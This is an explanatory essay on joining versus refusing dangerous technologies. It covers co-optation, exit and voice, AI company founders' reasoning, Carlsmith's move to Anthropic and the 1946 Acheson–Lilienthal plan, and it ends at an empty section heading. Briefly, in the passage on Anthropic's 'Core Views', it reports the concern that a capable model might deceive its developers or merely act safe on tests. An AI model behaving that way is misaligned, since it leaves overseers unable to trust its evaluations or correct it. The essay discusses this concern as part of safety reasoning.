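# Joining a dangerous technology instead of opposing it: the arguments, the record and the risks

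## What it means to join a dangerous technology

Joining a dangerous technology means trying to reduce its danger by taking part in building, owning, spreading or using it. Refusal means declining to take part, whether or not one also campaigns against the technology. Suppose Ana, a microbiologist, believes that experiments that make viruses spread more easily could start a pandemic. A laboratory about to run such experiments offers her a job as head of containment. She could take it and run the work more carefully than the next candidate would, or turn it down and spend the same years pressing for a ban. Physicists recruited to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, faced a similar choice, as do researchers with offers from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

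### The argument for joining

In its simplest form, the argument for joining is that the technology is coming whatever Ana does, and that opposing it will either fail or only remove careful people from the decisions about it. On this view, careful people should take part because a dangerous technology does less harm when the people working on it are careful.

Ana can accept every step of this argument and still wish that nobody had thought of the technology, because she is comparing two worlds that both contain it. But the argument needs two assumptions that its short form leaves out. The first is that her work won't hasten the danger more than her care reduces it, and the second is that she will still be careful after ten years on the laboratory's payroll.

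The claim that the technology is coming anyway is also much easier to defend for one person than for many. The laboratory will hire someone else if Ana alone refuses, but if every microbiologist with her worries refused, it might have to wait, run a smaller programme, or explain to its funders why so few good people will work there.

Some people reject the argument even for a single recruit. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against taking jobs at the leading AI companies. Its author doesn't expect one extra researcher to improve the odds of a safe outcome much, even one who resists the company's incentives. The essay adds that a binding agreement might stop that researcher from sharing any important safety insight outside the company.

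### The forms joining takes

People have meant quite different things by taking part:

- Working for an existing developer: a person takes a job, often in safety, security or policy, at an organisation that is already building the technology.
- Founding a rival developer: people who distrust the existing builders set up their own organisation, as the OpenAI staff who left to start Anthropic did.
- Public or international ownership: a state, or a body of states, takes over the laboratories and plants so that no private firm or single nation controls them.
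- Promoting harmless uses under inspection: governments that have the technology offer others its civil benefits, and inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons.
- Acquiring the capability for defence: a government grows a pathogen in order to make a vaccine, or learns to break into computers in order to protect its own.
- Merging with the technology: people connect themselves to machines, for instance through brain implants, so that humans can keep up with the systems they fear.

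These differ a good deal in how easily the joiner can stop. Ana can resign. The founder of a company has to answer to investors and staff, and a government that has trained another country's nuclear engineers cannot undo that training. Sensible advice for an employee, such as "try it and leave if it goes wrong", may therefore be poor advice for a state.

### Dual-use and the counterfactual

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A nuclear reactor produces electricity and can also produce plutonium. Research on how a virus adapts to human cells helps vaccine designers, and it would also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. A person who finds a flaw in software can report it to the manufacturer or use it to break in.

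Safety work can also be dual-use, which complicates the joiner's position. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. The method helps developers control their models, and most researchers regard it as a safety technique. It has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. The organisation guesses that a lot of such research still reduces risk on balance, but concedes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

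The counterfactual is what would have happened had a given person or organisation not taken part. For Ana, the relevant comparison is between the laboratory with her and the laboratory with whoever would have got the job instead. Some invented figures show how the sum works. Suppose the other candidate would oversee ten experiments a year, each with a 0.4% chance of letting a virus escape, and Ana would cut that chance to 0.3%. The expected number of escapes falls from 0.04 a year to 0.03, and Ana has done some good. Now suppose that she is also better at the rest of the job, so that under her the laboratory gets through fifteen experiments. The figure rises to 0.045. Every single experiment is safer than it would have been, and her joining has still made an escape more likely. (The break-even point is a little over thirteen experiments.)

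Replaceability is the degree to which someone who refuses a role would be replaced by another person doing the same work. Joiners sometimes excuse work that they admit is harmful by arguing that someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. An employer's offer is some evidence that the recruit will do the work better than the runner-up, and so could do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so another willing recruit probably increases the total amount of work done. Common-sense morality also counts against doing harm oneself, even if somebody else would do it otherwise.

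An anonymous adviser quoted in the guide takes the other side. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds roughly one part in 6,000 to the field's effort, while what that person learns could matter much more to safety. The fraction is rough because researchers' contributions vary enormously. The adviser also limits the argument to individuals, so it doesn't cover a major laboratory or a large funder, whose entry alone can change the pace of a field.

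Some uses of replaceability are also inconsistent. If Ana discounts the harm she does because another person would have done it, she must also discount the good that person would have done, and claim credit only for the difference between them. The case for joining therefore depends on her being unusually careful while speeding up development no more than her replacement would, and people who are good at a job tend to be good at both.

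### Selznick on co-optation

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, studied what happens when an organisation brings in people who might otherwise have opposed it. His 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress had set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop fertiliser in a poor region of the South. The authority was a new federal body in a region with strong institutions of its own. Its leaders adopted what they called a grass-roots policy of working through state and local bodies rather than bypassing them. To find out what this meant in practice, Selznick used interviews, internal papers and office gossip as well as the public record.

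In farming it meant the land-grant colleges, the public universities that taught agriculture, and the county agents who carried their advice to farmers. The colleges had a supporter in Harcourt Morgan, one of the authority's three directors, who was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes him as a natural organisation man who was comfortable with committee politics and saw farming as his main responsibility. Under him the authority let the colleges run much of its fertiliser programme in the field. In return it gained local allies, whose support helped protect the rest of its work, especially electricity.

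Selznick found that winning this support compromised the authority's other policies. Its farming staff shared the outlook of the colleges and of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The staff resisted other federal agencies that wanted to work in the valley, including one that helped poor tenants and one that promoted soil conservation. They also pressed the authority to buy less of the land around its reservoirs, which conservation-minded colleagues had wanted to keep in public hands. In agriculture, the authority ended up siding with the region's established interests, even though it was a showpiece of New Deal reform.

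Selznick called it co-optation when an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership to ward off a threat to itself. In what he called informal co-optation, outsiders who already have power get a real say over policy, usually without public acknowledgement, as the colleges did. In formal co-optation, people get a visible place in the organisation and a share of the responsibility, but the power stays where it was. He classed the local farmers' associations that helped administer the authority's programmes as formal co-optation.

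So influence runs both ways. The authority changed its own aims in neutralising a possible enemy. *Missing in Action* (2015), a review of Selznick's wider work, identifies how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals as one of his main concerns. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2000), a talk given fifty years after the book came out, Selznick was still warning against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals.

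This shows that people who join an institution can change it, but the colleges had buildings, budgets, county agents and friends in Congress, and they kept all of these after they began to work with the authority. Ana brings only herself. Unless she has backing outside the laboratory, her situation looks closer to that of the farmers' associations, and the laboratory may benefit more from her good reputation than she does from her position there.

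She may also change her mind through absorption, in which people who join an organisation to change it come to share its aims and interests. Some people consulted by 80,000 Hours warned against jobs at AI companies for this reason. They thought a recruit's views may shift through the influence of colleagues, without any argument the recruit would endorse on reflection. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that colleagues may also have good arguments, and suggests keeping friends outside the company so that not everyone in the recruit's circle depends on its success for their income.

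Selznick's evidence is a single case, and scholars still argue about it. *Power Plays*, a later historical study, re-examines his account of the authority's early years and puts conflict at the centre, including what its publisher's summary calls "ruthless domination". *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's book with inspiring research on organisations as sites of political struggle among interest groups, which fits either reading. The Tennessee study gives a believable mechanism by which insiders and institutions change each other, but it doesn't show Ana how often the insiders prevail.

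### Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they work for, belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, argue and organise from within, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice a chance to work.

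In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman generally treated exit, or leaving, as requiring no sacrifice unless a person feels loyalty, while voice, or speaking up, takes time, effort and sometimes money. This difference makes people more likely to leave. Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice, partly because in some situations the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit.

Voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit. Suppose Ana objects to an experiment, and the laboratory's director has to decide whether to spend three months changing it. If he is sure she will stay whatever he does, he can ignore her and face only an unpleasant meeting. If he thinks she would resign, and that the laboratory would then lose a year finding someone the regulator trusts, changing the experiment is the shorter delay. Her threat works only if her departure would hurt the laboratory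 and the director believes she would really go.

Pay can undermine that belief. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies pay well, often in ways that reward people for staying, and that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. It advises employees to be ready to quit and to keep savings and intellectual influences outside the company. It also says that internal complaints and resignations probably make no difference in many cases and may backfire, and that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there.

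Ana's threat to resign is also weaker if she is easy to replace. If she took the job because someone else would have done the work anyway, the director can expect someone else to do it after she leaves. A recruit who is easy to replace does little extra harm by joining, but also has little leverage once inside. Her resignation may still have a public effect, because a head of containment who resigns and explains why tells regulators and journalists something they could not easily have learned otherwise.

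Hirschman also saw that exit can be too easy. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. His starting example was the Nigerian railways. Customers with the strongest reasons to complain about poor service could send their goods by lorry instead. Their departure did the railway little harm, because it could count on public money to cover its losses, and no one likely to complain was left. Joiners have much the same worry about a laboratory that all the careful people have left.

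Some organisations also produce harms that nobody can escape by resigning. If Ana leaves and a virus gets out, she can still catch it. That gives her a reason to stay and keep arguing, but Hirschman thought people rely on it for too long. He discussed officials in the Johnson administration who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and therefore easy to dismiss.

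### Four questions that divide the positions

Joiners and refusers often agree about how dangerous a technology is. They disagree on four other questions, and someone can side with the joiners on some and the refusers on others.

The case for joining depends partly on whether the technology would be built anyway. If it would, refusing to join gives up influence and prevents little. If it wouldn't, the people who join may be supplying skill or respectability that the project lacked. Timing also matters, because even if the technology is eventually built, a ten-year delay leaves ten more years to prepare for it.

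A new developer with good safety practices might slow the race or speed it up. Its rivals might copy those practices, and it might take staff and money that less careful firms would have used. But it also adds a competitor, and 80,000 Hours thinks it's possible that progress at one AI company speeds up the others through rivalry, leaks or published findings.

*Do joiners keep their influence?* The argument for working inside depends on joiners keeping their aims and enough influence to act on them. Those who refuse to join expect that joiners will adopt the organization's aims or end up in positions without power.

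Civil or defensive uses of a dangerous technology can both contain the danger and spread it. A country that accepts reactors under inspection lets inspectors in, but it also acquires trained engineers and material that might later serve a weapons programme. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus to prepare a vaccine has the virus before the vaccine is ready.

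## The case for building it carefully or working inside

People who feared advanced AI helped to found three of the companies that now build it: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote a 2022 post on why people worried about AI so rarely oppose AI companies. He pointed out that these people keep starting such companies and leading investment in them.

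### Why the founders started companies

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said he always imagined that as superintelligence came close, developers would pause performance improvements and examine their systems in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. Alexander speculates that the founders hoped to gather the field's talent in one company under careful leaders, who could take their time checking everything because they had no competitors. Hassabis doesn't seem to have dropped the idea of a pause. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, from March 2026, that Hassabis had informally agreed, in principle, to stop AI research if every other company did.

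OpenAI's founders cannot have reasoned this way, since starting a second company gave DeepMind a competitor to race against. When they announced OpenAI, they said human-level AI could benefit society enormously, but could also do enormous damage if people built or used it badly. Alexander admits he doesn't fully understand why they thought another developer would help. Sam Altman, a co-founder who now runs the company, had suggested that AI could protect humanity from other dangers, such as asteroids. Alexander compares this with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001% per century and the risk from AI at 10%. By those estimates, Altman's argument fails unless the asteroid stands for a much more likely danger, such as an engineered plague or a nuclear war. Altman also feared that rich people would use AI to replace everyone's labour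 and keep the gains. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which offered some protection against that, so he may have thought it would be a better owner of the technology than DeepMind.

Anthropic grew out of a dispute inside OpenAI. By 2017 Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher there, was publicly warning that companies might race to build AI and neglect safety, and he hoped they could learn to cooperate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the New Yorker's reporting. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley showed OpenAI's executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert an arms race, eventually by working with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

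Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (2024), a profile for TIME. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Amodei attributes the move to trust and shared values among the founders, and declined to tell Perrigo whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. The founders also tried to build caution into the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against investors' returns. A trust whose members own no shares appoints some of the directors. Perrigo points out that power still rests with a small, unaccountable group.

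### The reasoning in "Core Views on AI Safety"

Anthropic set out its reasoning in 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company thought AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this impact could begin within a decade. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019, several of the future founders had shown that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data.

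Anthropic gave two reasons to worry about fast AI progress. People may be unable to supervise a system more capable than they are, much as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid change could also disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, which would make careful development harder.

The company then argued that scientists and engineers rarely make fast progress without close contact with the thing they study. Some dangers, such as a model that successfully deceives its developers, may appear only in very capable systems. Large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow. Researchers who work only on small models may therefore spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Anthropic concluded that safety research needs an organisation that puts safety first and can work with the largest models.

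Anthropic acknowledged the objection that safety research of this kind might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. It answered that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act but gave no rule for making it.

Anthropic said that it didn't know how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and the company's next steps depend on the answer. If safety is easy, its work will mostly speed up the benefits of AI and reduce lesser harms. If safety is difficult but possible, the company should find and spread safe ways to train powerful models. If safety is close to impossible, it should collect the evidence and warn the world, so that institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Anthropic said that it should act as though this last case might be true until it has enough evidence to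 rule it out.

A company that is serious about building a dangerous technology carefully has to be able to discover that its own business should stop. Anthropic saw that safety tests might not show this, because a model that passes very hard tests may be safe or may only be acting safe, and the results would look the same. This is one reason it made what it called a big, risky bet on interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a model.

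### What a careful developer is supposed to achieve

Supporters of careful building usually make several claims together. These claims need to be assessed separately, because some could be true while others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

If safety research needs frontier models, the most useful findings should come from people with access to the newest models and a lot of computing power, and outsiders using older or public models should miss those findings or reach them late. University groups repeatedly finding the same flaws in models that anyone can download would be evidence against this claim. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't by itself justify founding a company, since an existing developer could give outside researchers access. Anthropic's answer is that somebody also has to build the findings into real products quickly, and that this takes an organisation with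 practice at doing so.

Amodei puts more weight on what he calls a race to the top, in which one developer's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. Anthropic's main tool for this was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped that rivals would feel pressure to make similar pledges and that binding laws would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, made a commercial version of the argument, saying the company would show that safer technology makes more money.

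For a race to the top to work, rivals have to copy the expensive parts of a policy and keep to them when doing so costs sales. At first, a policy that companies intend to honour looks much like one that they will drop under pressure. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments could easily give way to the profit motive, and that governments now had to stop companies from setting their own thresholds. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

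Another supposed benefit is credibility with governments. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its chatbot Claude but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Many people in AI safety took the decision to hold Claude back as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and felt that this gave Amodei's warnings extra weight when he testified to the Senate in July 2023. Amodei told Perrigo that if safety proved nearly impossible, he would want strong enough evidence to tell officials that there was a clear and present danger. He didn't think he could credibly say so in 2024.

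If he is right, we would expect officials to act on evidence from a leading developer after ignoring similar warnings from academics and campaigners. We would also expect the developer to press for rules that cost it money. But the developer could just as easily use its access to officials for ordinary lobbying. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI companies' governance staff often do useful work, but warns that they are helping to shape the rules for their own employers and their employers' competitors.

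The most ambitious claim is that a careful organisation should be in the lead at the decisive moment. In 2022 Alexander imagined a single team so far ahead that it could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. By 2026 he was defending a less comfortable version, which he called plan C. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it critically in his essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). (SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy he opposes.) Under plan C, the careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that people who openly want to dominate have in effect the same plan, because each group believes it is the good one and should therefore get there first.

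Plan C has two requirements that an outsider could check. The careful company must be ahead near the end by long enough to do useful safety work, and it must spend that time on safety rather than on extending its lead. People disagree about how long the lead must be. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, called it extremely wild to expect a solution from a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander thought a really good version of the plan had a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe and supposed that the risk would be a little less than half as large in such a favourable world.

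OpenAI has made a different argument for moving quickly. As 80,000 Hours reports it, releasing AI products as they develop gives society time to adapt, whereas a long delay could end with the sudden arrival of something extremely powerful. Chips would keep accumulating during a delay, so progress might be faster when it resumed. If this is right, governments and other institutions should adjust roughly as fast as the products improve. 80,000 Hours remarks that Altman's pursuit of large chip ventures casts doubt on his sincerity, although the argument could still be correct.

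### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Someone deciding whether to take a job doesn't have to settle all this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, in November 2025 after about seven years there, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Explaining the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that companies like Anthropic are building something that will destroy humanity's entire future, and added that everyone who works there should face this directly.

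Carlsmith first considered whether Anthropic does more good than harm. An AI company is better placed than outsiders to study its own frontier models and share the results, show people alarming behaviour in them, set industry norms, and support regulation with the authority of a firm that would have to obey it. He thought that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that they outweighed its contribution to racing and faster progress. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he cautioned that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusted any forecast in which the company does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation, with less confidence than he would have liked.

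That judgement didn't decide the matter for Carlsmith, because a person can do good at an organisation that does harm. He granted that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing. But he knew several safety-minded people at companies he thought much worse than Anthropic, and believed they were right to be there. He recognised that good consequences might not be enough to make a job morally permissible, and relied here more on his intuitions about those people than on a worked-out theory.

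Carlsmith supports capability restraint, his term for limiting or halting the development of more capable AI, ideally by enforceable agreement. Some people conclude that safety advocates should work only on restraint, and should do so from outside the AI companies. Carlsmith replied that most versions of restraint give safety researchers more time, so somebody still has to do the research, and that companies can advance restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

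He conceded five costs:

- Distorted views: he accepted that absorption could happen to him. He had published his main views before joining and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He wouldn't promise never to move towards his colleagues' views, since they might be right.
- Equity: a salary and shares give an employee reasons to protect the company's commercial success. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares fall, and accepted that some risk remained.
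- Limits on speech: Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he expected informal pressure as well. If he found that he couldn't write as he wanted to, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave.
- Concentration of talent: Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and may make others reluctant to criticise it. He had no real answer to this and said that he was mostly biting the bullet.
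- Apparent endorsement: his arrival might lead people to trust the company too much. He wrote the essay partly to prevent that, and said in it that he worried more about AI escaping human control than most of Anthropic's leaders and staff seemed to.

Carlsmith also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would allow none of them to try. He thought the only good reason to try is that someone else will otherwise. Some rivals say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and he argued that Anthropic would not get those rivals to stop by stopping itself. This was his answer to the objection that each company should follow the rule it wants all of them to follow, and stop. He still thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

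One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum thought Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that he would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. We can check the downsides he listed against what happens in his own case and in others like it. If the argument for individuals joining is sound, we should see people who join for safety reasons keep saying things that embarrass their employers, change some decisions, and leave when their own conditions for leaving are met.

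### Which jobs 80,000 Hours recommends

In a guide last revised substantially in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says that a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some people and extremely harmful for others, depending mostly on the role. It recommends technical safety research, some governance work, writing and carrying out safety policies, and information security, which includes protecting models from theft. It thinks securing powerful systems probably does good even at an irresponsible company.

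Most jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and bring more powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours includes research on more capable models in this group, along with sales, marketing, communications, fundraising, personnel and most operations work. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to feel very good about helping it win. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI progress, though it allows exceptions.

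80,000 Hours gives several warnings about what happens after a person applies to an AI company. Some companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs. Employees may honestly praise their company's plans, but the company selected them partly because they believe in those plans. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent testing groups may also be wary of hiring former employees who still hold shares. 80,000 Hours discloses that it has a possible conflict of interest because a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

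80,000 Hours now also appeals to people who already have these jobs. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy, founded a research group and co-wrote a widely read forecast, *AI 2027*. Leung and Kokotajlo did these things after leaving OpenAI, so their cases are better evidence for taking such a job for a while than for staying in it.

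In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander suggests that insiders bargain together. He argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave. American law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, and he thinks this would cover several safety issues, such as whistleblower protection and safety team staffing. Deals between unions also attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so researchers at rival firms could agree to refuse the same risky design. Acting together would make Hirschman's threat of exit stronger than it is when one person resigns alone.

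### Alliance with the companies

Alexander's 2022 post makes the argument for a whole movement. He begins by saying that the arrangement looks odd, as if Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one fossil fuel community and went to the same parties. He then asks why AI companies shouldn't be treated the way environmental activists treat oil companies.

He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones most responsive to shaming, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Regulation could slow all the American companies, but then China might get there in 2048. He made these dates up, and admitted that the answer could change if the real choice were between 2030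 and 2060, since thirty years might be enough to transform safety research.

He then listed the benefits of the alliance. The companies pay for safety teams that do good work and give them access to the latest models. Safety advocates also need to recruit AI researchers, who might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if the advocates tried to stop AI research. Friendly companies might also agree to temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or even slow down near the end. He found the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

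If this account is right, companies will keep funding safety teams after the teams bring bad news, and public campaigns will slow careful companies more than careless ones. Alexander wasn't confident about the companies, and wrote that Anthropic would probably eventually turn to building what it had warned against. Selznick's work on co-optation suggests that a movement may also become reluctant to oppose companies it depends on for money and access.

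In late 2026 Alexander extended the argument in a post called "Against SURA". According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that a global pause would be best and that people should work for one, but that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, Alexander argues, many of the good outcomes would depend on careful people at careful companies, and telling those people to quit would make such outcomes less likely. Mowshowitz rejects the conclusion but agrees that the need to prepare for a failed pause is Alexander's strongest point. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause alone and start again if nobody followed.

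### The charge that the warnings are a corporate plot

All these arguments assume that the people making them mean what they say, which many critics doubt. In October 2026 Alexander answered the claim that AI companies talk about catastrophe for profit, and distinguished three versions of it. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. The second is that they distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is that they encourage regulatory capture, because governments that consider AI too dangerous for most companies may let only a few large ones build it. *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, published in the newsletter Dossier, makes charges of this kind and accuses Anthropic of a "commercially useful" pessimism that helps to promote its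 sale of shares.

Alexander replied that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both begun warning the public. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton says he left Google so that he could speak out. Several people have also given up money to leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares.

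Alexander also showed that some company leaders had these fears before they had companies. The record of an October 2013 debate about AI strategy includes Amodei, who didn't work in the technology industry at the time. He thought, too, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz argues that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be strange if such talk were marketing.

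This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that favour their own company. The Dossier writer accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but objects that they want to control it themselves. Alexander wrote in 2022 that rules allowing only three big companies to pursue human-level AI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy safety advocates and delight the companies. He hated the idea but said he would go along with it if nothing else would work. To judge that charge, it would help to know whether the big AI companies support rules that restrict them as much as their smaller competitors. Amodei told Perrigo that much of what Anthropic advocates would not help large companies.

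## The case for taking it into public or shared hands

Some people accept that a dangerous technology is coming but don't trust any one company or country to develop it carefully. They want a public body to own the dangerous parts and answer to everyone those parts could harm. The American government took up such a plan for atomic energy in 1946, and people who want shared ownership of AI still argue about why it failed.

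### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, became chairman of a committee on the control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that Selznick later wrote about. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They visited the bomb plants and argued for more than seven weeks. At first they expected only to list alternatives, but they agreed on a plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

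The consultants started from a declaration by the American, British and Canadian leaders that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. They studied the obvious response, a ban with inspectors to check that nobody was making the weapons, in some detail and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

The main difficulty was that making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve nearly the same steps for most of the process. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the finished product, and know as much about each stage as the people running it. They would also have to keep up with new methods, because they could not search effectively for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good engineers would want to spend their careers policing other engineers.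 By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start cheating.

Barnard and colleagues proposed to change what counts as a violation. If only an international authority may mine uranium, a country that opens its own mine is already in violation, and other governments can react without proving anything about its motives. Under a ban on bombs alone, inspectors would have to follow the ore for years to find out what the country meant to do with it.

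This works only if someone can say which activities to reserve for the authority. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved a large part of one of three problems: getting the raw materials, making enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. They divided the field roughly as follows.

| Activity | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The authority only |
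| Separating uranium-235, or making plutonium in reactors | The authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority only |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and with some supervision |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Nations and companies, with no limits on safety grounds |

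The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because the fuel for a safe power reactor had to come from a dangerous plant. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous ones, so the authority would own around half of any large atomic power industry.

They also relied heavily on denaturing, or treating the fuel so that it would still run a reactor but wouldn't readily make a bomb. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Outsiders soon questioned this, and the head of the wartime bomb project called his leading scientists together to work out how much safety denaturing provided, according to the State Department's April 1946 press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,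 state that the kind of fuel the consultants imagined is not technically possible.

So the consultants misclassified at least one important activity. They had expected such mistakes and wanted the authority to keep revising its classifications as knowledge advanced, which would require it to have its own laboratories, including some for studying explosives. Anthropic similarly argues that safety researchers need to work with frontier models, but the consultants wanted frontier work to be done by a body with no lawful competitors.

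The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, reactors and separation plants, sell the by-products and lease out denatured fuel. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical help, and would notice anything odd while there. If the authority suspected something at a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

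The proposed international authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread among nations, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no advantage over others that could do the same. This safeguard was also dangerous, because if the scheme had collapsed after ten years, several countries would have had facilities that only the United States had in 1946.

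### How Baruch changed the plan

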